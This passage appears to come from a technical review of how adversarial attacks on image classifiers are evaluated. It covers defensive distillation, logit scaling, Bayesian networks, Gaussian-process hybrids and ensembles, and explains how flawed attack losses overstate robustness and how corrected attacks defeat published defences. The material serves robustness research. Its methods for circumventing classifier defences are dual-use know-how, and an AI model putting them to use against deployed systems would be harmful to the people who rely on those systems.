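Defensive distillation, which enlarges the logits by training at a high softmax temperature T, is the best-studied case of saturation. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST test images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% at T = 100. The success rate of an older targeted attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels at a time, fell to 0.45%.

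Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both JSMA and their own L2 attack. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as the original distillation paper had found. The mean distance that the L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). This distance should have grown if distillation had moved the decision boundaries away from the images, so the temperature affected only whether JSMA could find the adversarial examples.

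Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, skipped the first network and soft labels used in defensive distillation. They trained a single network at high temperature, then reset the temperature to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting networks were about as accurate and as resistant to attack as those trained with the full method. This suggests that the resistance comes from the scale of the logits rather than from anything the second network learns from the first.

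### When logits alone are not enough

JSMA also failed in a version that uses the logits, so access to them is not enough on its own. At each step, JSMA searches for two pixels that raise the target's score and lower the sum of all the other scores. It gives equal weight to a change of 10 in any logit, even though that change can transform the probabilities if it is in the leading logit and has almost no effect if it is in a logit 100 below the leader. It may therefore reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15. Distillation makes this problem worse because it multiplies the logits.

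Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, repaired JSMA by going back to probabilities. They divided the logits by T, applied the softmax and chose the pixel p that maximised

2 · ∂p̂_t/∂x_p − sum_j ∂p̂_j/∂x_p

where p̂ denotes the softened probabilities. These always add up to 1, so the sum of their derivatives is zero, and the rule simply picks the pixel that most increases the target's softened probability. At T = 100, the repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, less than 5% of the image. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had designed the changes for distilled networks.

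An attacker who has only probabilities could soften them by raising them to the power 1/T, but 32-bit arithmetic rounds most of a distilled network's small probabilities to zero. A 64-bit softmax would keep many of them, because it rounds a probability to zero only when its logit is more than about 700 below the largest logit. This gap cannot exceed the sum of all the logits' absolute values, which averaged 482 at T = 100. The sum's standard deviation was 457, so some images might still exceed the limit.

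### The unexplained failure of the fast gradient sign method

Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed when the logits were divided by T. They cite a short report by Papernot and McDaniel for this failure, but the report describes only the ordinary attack, without the division.

Katzir and Elovici explain part of the puzzle. For a correct class y, the gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy is

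sum_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

On a distilled network, every p_i in this sum can round to zero, and then the untargeted attack takes no step. This saturation does not weaken the gradient of a targeted attack, which lowers the cross-entropy of a class t whose probability is near zero. The derivative of that loss is close to −1 with respect to z_t and close to 1 with respect to z_y, so the gradient is about ∇z_y − ∇z_t. This is also the gradient of the logit margin when y has the highest logit of any class other than t.

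Katzir and Elovici tested this with networks that distinguished only two MNIST digits. At T = 30, distillation blocked the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, but the targeted versions of both attacks succeeded. With two classes, moving the image away from one class means moving it towards the other. In exact arithmetic, raising the loss for the first class and lowering the loss for the second would therefore change the image in the same direction, and a sign-based attack would take the same step either way. Rounding is thus the only difference between the attacks that failed and those that worked.

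By the same reasoning, if dividing the logits prevents the rounding, the untargeted step on a two-class network should succeed as often as the targeted one. But with ten classes, the untargeted gradient mixes nine directions, and dividing by T makes their weights more equal. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, found that high-temperature training leaves an image's internal features almost equally far from every wrong class. One step towards the average of nine equally distant classes may reach none of them. This could explain the failure that puzzled Carlini and Wagner, but neither later paper tested the fast gradient sign method with divided logits.

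Katzir and Elovici also argue that no defence can block targeted attacks without making the network untrainable, because the attacks and training use the same gradient. However, their derivation covers only the softmax and the cross-entropy, so a defence could still disrupt the gradient between the logits and the pixels, or move the decision boundary further from the image.

### Transfer from an ordinary network

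An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients by attacking a different network and transferring the results. Carlini and Wagner generated adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and submitted them to a distilled one. They varied κ, the margin by which the target class must lead on the first network. The share of examples that transferred between two ordinary networks, each trained on half of the data, rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. Transfer to a network distilled at T = 100 reached 100% only at κ = 40.

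This method is useful against a model that doesn't expose its logits because the attacker uses the logits of a substitute network and needs only labels from the model under attack. A successful transfer confirms that adversarial examples exist even if every direct attack fails. However, a larger κ moves the image further from the original, so a transfer attack is better at exposing a false claim of immunity than at measuring robustness. Two MNIST networks of the same design are also an easy case, and transfer to a very different architecture may need a larger κ or may fail.

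### Dividing the logits of a finished network

Distillation changes how a network learns, so a distilled network and an ordinary one differ in more than the scale of their logits. A more controlled experiment divides all the logits of a single trained network by a positive constant. This changes none of the predicted labels, so it neither adds nor removes adversarial examples. Any change in measured robustness must therefore come from the attack.

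Croce and Hein divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 network by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Atzmon and colleagues had trained the network in 2019 with a method based on neural level sets. For each divisor, Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy for 1,000 test images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Larger divisors removed most of the zeros from the gradient and sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy.

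On the full test set, the network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 79.67% under their automated version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but to 41.16% with the targeted difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. A combination of four attacks lowered it to 40.22%. A tester who relied on the cross-entropy would have overstated robust accuracy by 39 percentage points and ranked this network far above the best CIFAR-10 network in the same study, which had 59.53% under an almost identical budget. Atzmon and colleagues did not make this mistake and had reported 43.17%, only about 3 points too high.

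Yu and colleagues' comparison of 100-step attacks included GAMA-PGD, which uses a margin between softmax probabilities. Under an L-infinity budget, it beat the logit margin on 14 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but on the level-set network it left a robust accuracy of 79.69%, almost twice what the logit margin left. Under an L2 budget, it did worse than the logit margin on all five CIFAR-10 networks, by 5 to 8 points, and Yu and colleagues do not explain why.

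### Multiplying the logits: the GAIRAT re-test

Sometimes an attack needs the logits scaled up rather than down. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) trains a network on adversarial examples and gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. It measures nearness by the number of PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained such a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with all logits multiplied by 10 before the softmax. They did the same to two networks trained by related methods. The table compares their results with the robust accuracies reported in each method's original paper for unscaled attacks. PGD-20 is one run of 20 steps, and PGD+ is five runs of 40 steps from different starting points.

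| Training method | PGD-20, unscaled | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+, unscaled | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training, which uses milder examples | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

Multiplying the logits strengthened the attack on GAIRAT and weakened it on the other two. GAIRAT led the other methods by 7 percentage points on the published PGD-20 figures, but it comes last when each network is scored under the attack most effective against it, with 43.27% compared with 45.80% and 46.08% for the others.

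Hitaj and colleagues attribute the effect to stronger gradients and cite Croce and Hein's rescaling experiment. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, whereas multiplying them brings a softmax closer to saturation. A more plausible explanation is that the GAIRAT network's logits were too close together. The gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability. If the logits are 0.3, 0.2 and 0, and the first class is correct, the weights of the two wrong classes are in a ratio of 1.2 to 1, so the attack pushes towards both almost equally. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the ratio to 7.4 to 1, and the attack then pushes mainly towards the runner-up, much as it would with a margin loss. Hitaj and colleagues did not publish the logits needed to decide between the two explanations.

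Hitaj and colleagues note that running the attack for 200 steps with a very small step size barely reduced GAIRAT's robust accuracy, so a tester who checked only that the attack had converged would have missed the problem. They found the factor of 10 by trying values from 0.01 to 100. An attacker who has only probabilities can run the same search by raising them to different powers. However, the evidence comes from one retrained network, and at the time of their report they had not yet run Croce and Hein's full combination of attacks on it.

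### High temperatures in larger networks

The early experiments on distillation used small networks. Xuan and colleagues ran a more recent version with the much deeper convolutional network ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer pretrained on the large ImageNet-21K dataset. They trained or fine-tuned both models at various temperatures, without adversarial training, then tested and attacked them at temperature 1. The attacks were 20-step PGD and a Carlini-Wagner attack, both with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

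| Training temperature | ResNet-50, PGD | ResNet-50, Carlini-Wagner | Transformer, PGD | Transformer, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 19.19% | 0% | 31.69% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 39.79% | 89.07% | 31.89% |
| 30 | 91.09% | 43.35% | 97.10% | 38.21% |
| 100 | 94.29% | 37.32% | 97.87% | 38.26% |

At temperature 100, ResNet-50 classified 95.05% of unaltered images correctly, so PGD changed the outcome for fewer than one image in 100. Xuan and colleagues describe this as enhanced robustness to untargeted attacks, but acknowledge that it does not hold against targeted ones. They argue that attacking at temperature 1 leaves the gradients unattenuated and so shows the network's true sensitivity. But a network trained at temperature 100 has learned to produce larger logits, and running it at temperature 1 is what saturated the distilled networks. Saturation explains the gap of 57 percentage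 points between the two attacks on the same ResNet-50 better than a real gain in robustness does. They did not try dividing the logits by the training temperature during the attack, which would test this directly.

The Carlini-Wagner figures are also an unreliable measure of the remaining robustness. On the ordinary ResNet-50, trained at temperature 1, this attack left 19.19% robust accuracy, while PGD left none. This version of the attack therefore missed many adversarial examples even without saturation, so the 37.32% at temperature 100 is only an upper limit. The experiment does show that the cross-entropy loss also fails on larger networks and on non-convolutional ones.

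### Image-text models

Models that match images with text have a large scale factor built in. CLIP, for example, turns an image and a description of each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", into vectors. The class scores are the cosines of the angles between the image vector and each description vector, divided by a temperature τ before the softmax. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) sets out this expression and uses it as the training loss for a more robust version of the model.

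The released CLIP models use a τ of about 0.01, which multiplies the cosines by 100, so a difference of 0.08 between two cosines becomes a logit margin of 8. This is harmless in single precision, where the top probability rounds to 1 only at a margin of about 16.6. In half precision, which many users choose to save memory, it rounds to 1 at about 7.6. Yu and colleagues' bound on the relative error of the cross-entropy gradient is also 2^13 (about 8,000) times larger in 16-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic.

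On undefended CLIP models, the scale factor evidently does not stop attacks. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that attacks reduce CLIP's accuracy from 85.09% to 0.66% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.16% to 0.21% on CIFAR-100. A better loss could hardly lower these results further. The choice of loss matters more for versions of CLIP fine-tuned on adversarial examples, three of which keep between 19.65% and 40.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the same comparison. Some of that accuracy could reflect a poorly scaled loss, as it did for GAIRAT. Few tests vary the loss, the scale and the number format on the same image-text model, so the size of any such error is unknown.

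## White-box experiments on models that average probabilities

When using probabilities weakens an attack on a softmax network, an attacker who has the parameters can use the logits instead. This is not possible for models that average many predictions, because no single logit vector produces their output.

A Bayesian neural network is one such model. Training gives it a probability distribution over weights, the posterior, instead of one fixed setting. Its probability for class i is the mean over that distribution, which programs estimate by drawing S settings of the weights, θ_1 to θ_S, at random:

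p_i(x) ≈ (1/S) sum_s p_i(x, θ_s)

An ensemble applies the same formula to a few networks trained from different random initial weights. In both cases, a white-box attacker can read each member's logits. A Gaussian-process classifier averages over functions instead of weights, and it may not use a softmax.

### A Gaussian process on top of a deep network

*Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) tested a hybrid that replaces the last layer of a convolutional network with a Gaussian process. The earlier layers turn the image into a list of features (100 in the MNIST model). From these, the Gaussian process computes a normal distribution over a latent value for each class.

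The Gaussian process compares inputs using a kernel, a measure of similarity that here falls towards zero as two feature lists move apart. The model therefore returns to its initial uncertainty far from the training data, whereas a linear layer followed by a softmax grows more confident. Bradshaw and colleagues expected this difference to make the hybrid harder to fool.

Its output layer is robustmax. For one draw of the latent values, robustmax gives probability 1 − β to the class with the highest value and shares β equally among the others. This output jumps between constants, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Averaging over all possible draws smooths it. If q_i is the probability that class i has the highest latent value, and m is the number of classes, the hybrid outputs

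p_i = (1 − β) q_i + β (1 − q_i) / (m − 1)

Since q_i changes smoothly with the image, an attacker can differentiate p_i. With ten classes and β = 0.001, every probability lies between 0.00011 and 0.999.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack on pseudo-logits

Bradshaw and colleagues converted the hybrid's probabilities to pseudo-logits by taking differences between log-probabilities, so that they could run the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on it. They ran the untargeted attack, otherwise unchanged, on 1,000 test images from each dataset, against both the hybrid and an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers.

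| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attacks on the ordinary network | 0 | 0 |
| Failed attacks on the hybrid | 381 | 207 |
| Mean extra L2 distance on the hybrid, successful attacks only | 0.529 | 0.071 |
| Range of pixel values | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the extra distance on MNIST would be about 0.26. The extra distance on CIFAR-10 is tiny, equivalent to changing 109 pixels by one brightness level each. Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that the hybrid appears more robust, since more attacks failed and the successful ones needed larger changes. However, architecture alone accounts for some variation in distance. On MNIST, fooling a deeper ordinary network also took larger changes than fooling the small one, though smaller than those needed to fool the hybrid.

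They then tested each model on the adversarial examples made for the others. The table gives the share of MNIST examples that each model misclassified, leaving out the 381 failures.

| Model attacked | Small ordinary network | Hybrid | Deeper ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ordinary network | 100% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Hybrid | 3.1% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Deeper ordinary network | 1.4% | 1.3% | 100% |

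On CIFAR-10, 1.2% of the examples made for the ordinary network fooled the hybrid, and 1.6% of those made for the hybrid fooled the ordinary network. Examples transferred just as poorly between the two ordinary networks, so these rates are no evidence that the hybrid resists transfer. Low rates are to be expected because Bradshaw and colleagues did not raise κ, which Carlini and Wagner had to do to get reliable transfer.

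Bradshaw and colleagues note that the failures don't rule out a better attack, because they used the attack's default parameters without tuning them. They hoped that converting the probabilities to pseudo-logits would make the defaults reasonable. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) cited the result as showing that the hybrid is more robust, but omitted the caveat.

### Why an attack can fail on a model that is not robust

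The Carlini-Wagner attack sets no maximum distance, so an image of a different digit counts as a success. Because the hybrid labels 99.3% of MNIST test images correctly, inputs with a different label existed for each of the 381 images, but the attack did not find them. These failures alone do not show how far away the nearest such input was.

A flat loss could explain them. The correct class's probability cannot rise above 1 − β, and a rival's cannot fall below β/(m − 1), so the pseudo-logit margin has a cap:

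log p_y − log p_c ≤ log( (1 − β)(m − 1) / β )

For β = 0.001 and ten classes, the cap is about 9.1. On CIFAR-10, the hybrid learned a β of about 0.04 during training, which gives a cap of about 5.4.

To see how this affects the slope, suppose only one rival competes with the correct class. Let u be the mean gap between their latent values, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. The rival has the higher latent value with probability Φ(−u), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table shows the resulting margin, and how fast it falls as u falls, with β = 0.001 and with β removed.

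| u | Margin, β = 0.001 | Slope, β = 0.001 | Margin, β = 0 | Slope, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 2.4 | 3.76 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 8.85 | 0.94 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 9.10 | 0.00005 | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 9.10 | 0.00000000005 | 35.0 | 8.1 |

At six standard deviations, the loss is about 29,000 times flatter than at the boundary. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem when they used raw probabilities. Taking logarithms solves it on a softmax network but not here, because robustmax has already added a fixed amount to the competing class's probability, and that amount is much larger than the part that depends on the image.

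In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the mean log-probability of the correct class on the 1,000 original images was −0.05, close to the maximum of −0.04 that robustmax allows with β = 0.04. Most of the attacks therefore probably started near this maximum, which fits the explanation that flatness stopped them. It does not prove that explanation, because an image can be near the maximum and still have a usable slope, as the row for u = 4 shows.

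Other explanations are possible. The kernel can also be flat, because an image whose features lie far from all the Gaussian process's reference points has almost no similarity to any of them, and a small change to the image doesn't alter that. The default number of steps may also have been too small.

An experiment could decide between these explanations. A tester could take the trained hybrid, set β to zero in the attack's loss only, and rerun the 381 failed attacks. As long as β is below 0.9 in a ten-class model, a class with a larger q_i also has a larger p_i, so this change affects neither the predicted labels nor which images are adversarial examples. If most attacks then succeeded at distances typical of the ordinary network, the cap caused the original failures, and they were not evidence of robustness. If they still failed, the tester could try a decision-based attack, which needs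 no gradient and works back towards the original from an image of another digit. Distances much longer than on the ordinary network would then support Bradshaw and colleagues' conclusion.

Someone who sees only the probabilities but knows β could remove the cap as well, by solving the robustmax formula for q_i:

q_i = ( p_i − β/(m − 1) ) / ( 1 − β − β/(m − 1) )

Rounding limits this because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 0.00011 are about 7 × 10^−12 apart, so a rival's effect is lost beyond roughly u = 6.8. Errors in the numerical integration that produces q_i could hide it at a smaller u.

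### Further attacks on Gaussian processes

Bradshaw and colleagues' results with the fast gradient sign method give another reason for doubt. On MNIST, the method raised the hybrid's error much more slowly than the ordinary network's. Yet the hybrid made more mistakes on examples generated for the ordinary network than on examples generated for itself, so the direct attack was failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

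They attribute this to the hybrid's nonlinearity, because a single step may leave the region where the model is confident without moving towards another class. That is plausible, and it means the hybrid's gradient was a poor guide even for an attack that ignores the gradient's size. The direct attack worked better on CIFAR-10, where both models failed after very small changes, although the hybrid still made fewer errors.

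Gradient-based attacks can fool Gaussian processes. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) directly attacked Gaussian-process classifiers on five two-class tasks: spam detection, two pairs of MNIST digits and two pairs of clothing items. They searched for the smallest input change that gave the wrong class a confidence of 0.95 without raising the model's uncertainty. Every attack caused a misclassification, although many stopped just short of the required confidence, at about 0.948. They chose Gaussian processes partly because the decision surface is smoother than a Bayesian network's, which makes the search easier.

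This result doesn't transfer directly to the hybrid, because the classifiers were small, with 750 training examples for each model, and had no deep network in front of them. But it is evidence against the idea that a Gaussian process is hard to attack because of its kernel. None of the later studies discussed here repeats the Carlini-Wagner attack on the hybrid, so the 381 failures remain unexplained.

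### Re-tests of Bayesian networks

Some researchers made the stronger claim that Bayesian networks are inherently robust to gradient-based attacks because they average over the posterior. Carbone and colleagues (2020) argued that the gradient of the averaged prediction vanishes as the amount of data approaches infinity. Their paper and a 2022 paper by Bortolussi and colleagues reported that Bayesian networks withstood attacks almost completely in experiments. In *Attacking Bayes* (2024), Feng, Rudner and colleagues examined the published code and repeated the MNIST experiments with a corrected attack at an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

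| Method of estimating the posterior | Attack | Robust accuracy, reported | Robust accuracy, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Fast gradient sign | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | Fast gradient sign | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

Researchers regard Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, as the most faithful to the true posterior. Variational inference is faster and fits a simpler distribution. Feng and colleagues dispute only the experiments, not the theory, and they found three faults in the attack code.

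The code mistakenly averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of computing the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Suppose three networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.01. The cross-entropy has a slope of 1 − p with respect to the correct class's logit margin, so averaging the gradients gives about 71% of the weight to the third network, which the attack has already fooled. The averaged probability has a slope proportional to p(1 − p) in each network's margin, which gives 92% of the weight to the second network, because its prediction is the least certain and a small change in its margin lowers the average most.

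The networks also had very large logits, so the gradients were exactly zero for many images, as with defensive distillation. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while generating adversarial examples, then tested the examples on the unmodified network.

The third fault affects only models that output probabilities. Standard attack software is written for logits and applies a softmax to its input. Here the input was already probabilities, so this was a second softmax. With ten classes, a prediction of 1 for one class and 0 for the rest becomes 0.23 for that class and 0.085 for each of the others. Feng and colleagues found this "double softmax" in every earlier study they examined.

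The double softmax probably did not cause the largest errors in the table. When the correct class has a probability near 1, the second softmax multiplies the gradient by about 0.85 and hardly changes its direction, so a single sign-based step from the original image would be much the same. The double softmax weakens the attack later, once the correct class has fallen to 0.01 and one rival holds the rest. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is then about 0.011 instead of 0.99, so pushing the image further past the boundary barely increases the loss. Feng and colleagues corrected the faults together, so their figures do not separate the effects.

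Other studies contained similar errors. Zhang and colleagues proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but their code computed each gradient on one randomly drawn network and used a step size of 10,000, which pushed every pixel to the edge of the allowed range at each step. Fixing these faults lowered robust accuracy at a budget of 0.16 from 11.38% to 4.22%. Wicker and colleagues' code for a robust training method had the double softmax and the averaged gradients, which produced a robust accuracy of 40% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Feng and colleagues put the true figure at around 6%.

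### Weak attacks favour the Bayesian model

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, with and without Bayesian methods, and attacked all of them through the averaged prediction. On CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18 and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 26.45% | 4.23% |
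| Variational inference over weights | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Variational inference over functions | 43.85% | 5.18% |

Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at each prediction and averages the results. A tester who ran only the fast gradient sign method would have found that the Monte Carlo dropout network led the ordinary one by 20 percentage points. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), the lead shrinks to less than half a point. On MNIST, however, the fast gradient sign method was more effective against several of the Bayesian networks than against the ordinary one.

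These experiments are good evidence against inherent robustness, because even simple attacks succeeded. They do not cover large networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Feng and colleagues could run that method only on a network with about 100,000 parameters.

Transferred examples are a particularly weak basis for the opposite claim. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) reported in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* that Bayesian networks were significantly more robust to attacks generated on an ordinary network. But the attacker in that experiment never uses the Bayesian model's gradients, and Bradshaw and colleagues' transfer table shows that such examples can do badly even between two ordinary networks.

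### Attacks on the reported uncertainty

A Bayesian model that is easy to fool might still be useful if it became visibly uncertain under attack. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) found that adversarial changes generally showed in a Gaussian process's uncertainty, though some models remained vulnerable. Those attacks aimed only to change the label. When Grosse and colleagues also required low uncertainty, the uncertainty on their examples looked normal, and many of the examples also fooled Bayesian networks without raising the networks' uncertainty.

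Feng and colleagues pursued the same aim with a two-stage attack called PGD+, which spends 40 steps changing the label and another 40 lowering the uncertainty. They mixed clean and adversarial images equally, had each model reject the images with the highest uncertainty, and averaged its accuracy over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score 50%. On CIFAR-10, all three Bayesian methods scored about 20% because they rejected the clean images first. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on MNIST, so it retained some ability to detect the attack.

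More recent work assumes that a Bayesian network must be trained to be robust. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational networks against a randomised model of the attacker, which in one version is a mixture of PGD, PGD+ and Carlini-Wagner attacks. It tests the networks with 50-step PGD and PGD+.

### Sampling error in the gradient

A random average also gives the attacker a moving target. The attacker computes a change δ from one set of sampled weights, and the model then classifies the altered image with another set. Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out when the change fails. If f_i is the averaged score of class i and the scores are linear in the input, the second set still gives the correct class y whenever

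(f_y − f_c) / ( ‖∇(f_y − f_c)‖₂ · cos α_c ) > ‖δ‖₂

for every wrong class c that δ moves the image towards. Here α_c is the angle between δ and the direction that would lower the margin fastest under the second set. For a fixed linear network and a margin loss on class c, the angle is zero and the left side is simply the distance to the boundary. Sampling noise widens the angle, so the same change covers less of that distance.

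Drawing more samples for the attack narrows the angle. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Däubener and Fischer turned an adversarially trained network into a Bayesian one and attacked it with gradients averaged over 1, 5 and 10 samples. Robust accuracy fell from 48.0% to 45.0% and then 43.9%. The number of samples that the model used for its own predictions had little effect. On Fashion-MNIST, a Bayesian network's robust accuracy was 35.8% with one prediction sample and 36.5% with 100.

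A fixed number of attack samples can thus make the noisier of two models look more robust. Däubener and Fischer compared the Bayesian network with an infinite mixture model, which has the same architecture and also averages over random weights, but learns their distribution by maximising the likelihood of the averaged prediction. The mixture's predictions varied more from sample to sample, and it kept 48.0% accuracy under the same attack, with 100 samples for each gradient. Some of its lead over the Bayesian network may be real, since fresh noise at prediction time hinders any attacker. A tester can find out how much by increasing the number of samples in each model's attack until that model's accuracy stops falling.

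More samples also reduce bias in the estimated gradient. The gradient of log p_i, where p_i is the averaged probability, is the mean of the networks' gradients ∇p_i(x, θ) divided by the mean of their probabilities. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, point out that replacing both means with sample averages gives a biased estimate, because the expected value of a ratio differs from the ratio of the expected values. They add a correction based on the difference between the estimate from a full batch of samples and the average of the estimates from its two halves. They choose the batch size at random and divide each correction by the probability of choosing that size, which makes the estimate unbiased.

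They used it to pull the model's whole output towards a chosen distribution. On a small Bayesian network trained on MNIST, slight changes to the images shifted the predictive uncertainty substantially, and it was easier to raise than to lower. They did not measure how much worse the simple, biased estimate would be at changing labels. Feng and colleagues attacked their networks successfully with only 10 samples per step and no correction, so the bias is evidently not a serious obstacle for ordinary attacks.

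### A loss on averaged logits

Every member of a Bayesian network has logits, so an attacker might average them and apply the usual margin loss. Däubener and Fischer tried this on their two Fashion-MNIST models because both often gave one class a probability of 1, which made the gradient zero. With 100 samples per attack, the Carlini-Wagner loss on averaged logits worked better than cross-entropy against the infinite mixture model, but brought no improvement against the Bayesian network.

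Their explanation is that a Bayesian network's output is a probability by definition, so gradients taken through the logits are distorted. Averaged logits can indeed favour a different class from averaged probabilities. But the infinite mixture also averages probabilities, and its members disagree more, so distortion alone would predict the opposite result. Perhaps the mixture was more saturated, and using logits helped more by escaping saturation than it hurt by distorting the gradients. The experiment changed saturation and distortion together, so its results cannot separate their effects.

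A different loss would avoid the saturation without the distortion. The attacker takes each network's log-probabilities from a fused log-softmax and combines them as

log p_i = log( sum_s exp( log p_i(x, θ_s) ) ) − log S

subtracting the largest term before taking exponentials, as in an ordinary softmax. If every network gives a rival a log-probability of −200, the rival's averaged probability rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, but this formula still returns −200. An attacker can compute the log-probability margin from it for any average of softmax networks, though not for the hybrid, where robustmax has already imposed its floor. Däubener and Fischer did not include it, and it would be the natural way to find out whether saturation protected their Bayesian network.

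### Ensembles tested by their own designers

In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) studied ensembles of two and four networks that average their softmax outputs. They relied on random starting weights to keep the members different, whereas some later defences train them to disagree. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks computed through the averaged probabilities, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

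| Model | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 9% | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks, averaged | 38% | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 45% | 44% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained as a single model | 52% | 52% |

Averaging two ordinary networks seems to have quadrupled robust accuracy after 20 attack steps, but the advantage disappeared after 500. Averaging slowed the attack but did not remove the adversarial examples. Confident member networks would have this effect, since the attack makes little progress until one of them becomes less confident, but Grefenstette and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

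The ensemble trained as a single model stayed ahead. At 500 steps it also beat a single network with the same number of parameters and a pair of networks adversarially trained separately, both at 47%. Grefenstette and colleagues still worried that the softmax inside each member might be masking gradients, so they attacked their best four-network ensemble without that softmax.

They did this in two ways. In the first, the attack computed a logit margin for each of the four networks and optimized their mean, while the ensemble still averaged probabilities. The strongest version left 49.7% robust accuracy, compared with 52% for a 20-step attack through the softmax. In the second, they changed the ensemble to average logits and attacked it. This change lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.6% to 86.4%, and robust accuracy was 48.7%. They concluded that the original ensemble's true robust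 accuracy is unlikely to be much below 48.7%.

The two figures make severe saturation unlikely. If hidden logits had been protecting this ensemble, accuracy should have dropped much more, as it did from 79% to 40% on the level-set network in Croce and Hein's tests. But 48.7% is not a lower bound for the original ensemble, because averaging logits gives a different classifier with its own boundaries. The first attack also has a weakness, because it gives all four members equal weight even though their accuracy varied widely. Attacked alone, the best kept 43.9% and the worst 23.7%, and the worst classified only 49% of unaltered images correctly. Grefenstette and colleagues suspect that members are more confident on the images where they are robust, and so count for more in the average there. Equal weighting would then suit the ensemble poorly, and an attack on the log-probability margin of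 the averaged output could find examples that both of their attacks missed.

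## Independent re-tests of networks with unusual output layers

Grefenstette and colleagues looked for weaknesses in their own ensemble. Other designers reported high robust accuracy under standard attacks, and outsiders then attacked the same models with a loss better suited to the output layer. The largest set of such re-tests is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry circumvented all thirteen published defences they tried. Four of these defences change how a network computes or learns its output. The table gives the robust accuracy of these four on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks.

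| Defence | Budget | Original tests | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting output codes | 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Generative classifier with a detector | 0.031 | Above 0% even at a budget of 0.098 | 1% |
| Class-centre loss | 0.031 | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| Ensemble-diversity training | 0.01 | 48% | 0% |

The original attacks on the networks with output codes and class-centre loss used an attack loss that was nearly flat. The generative classifier and the diverse ensemble withstood the original attacks for other reasons, so a better loss on the outputs does not always fix a failed attack.

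### Error-correcting output codes

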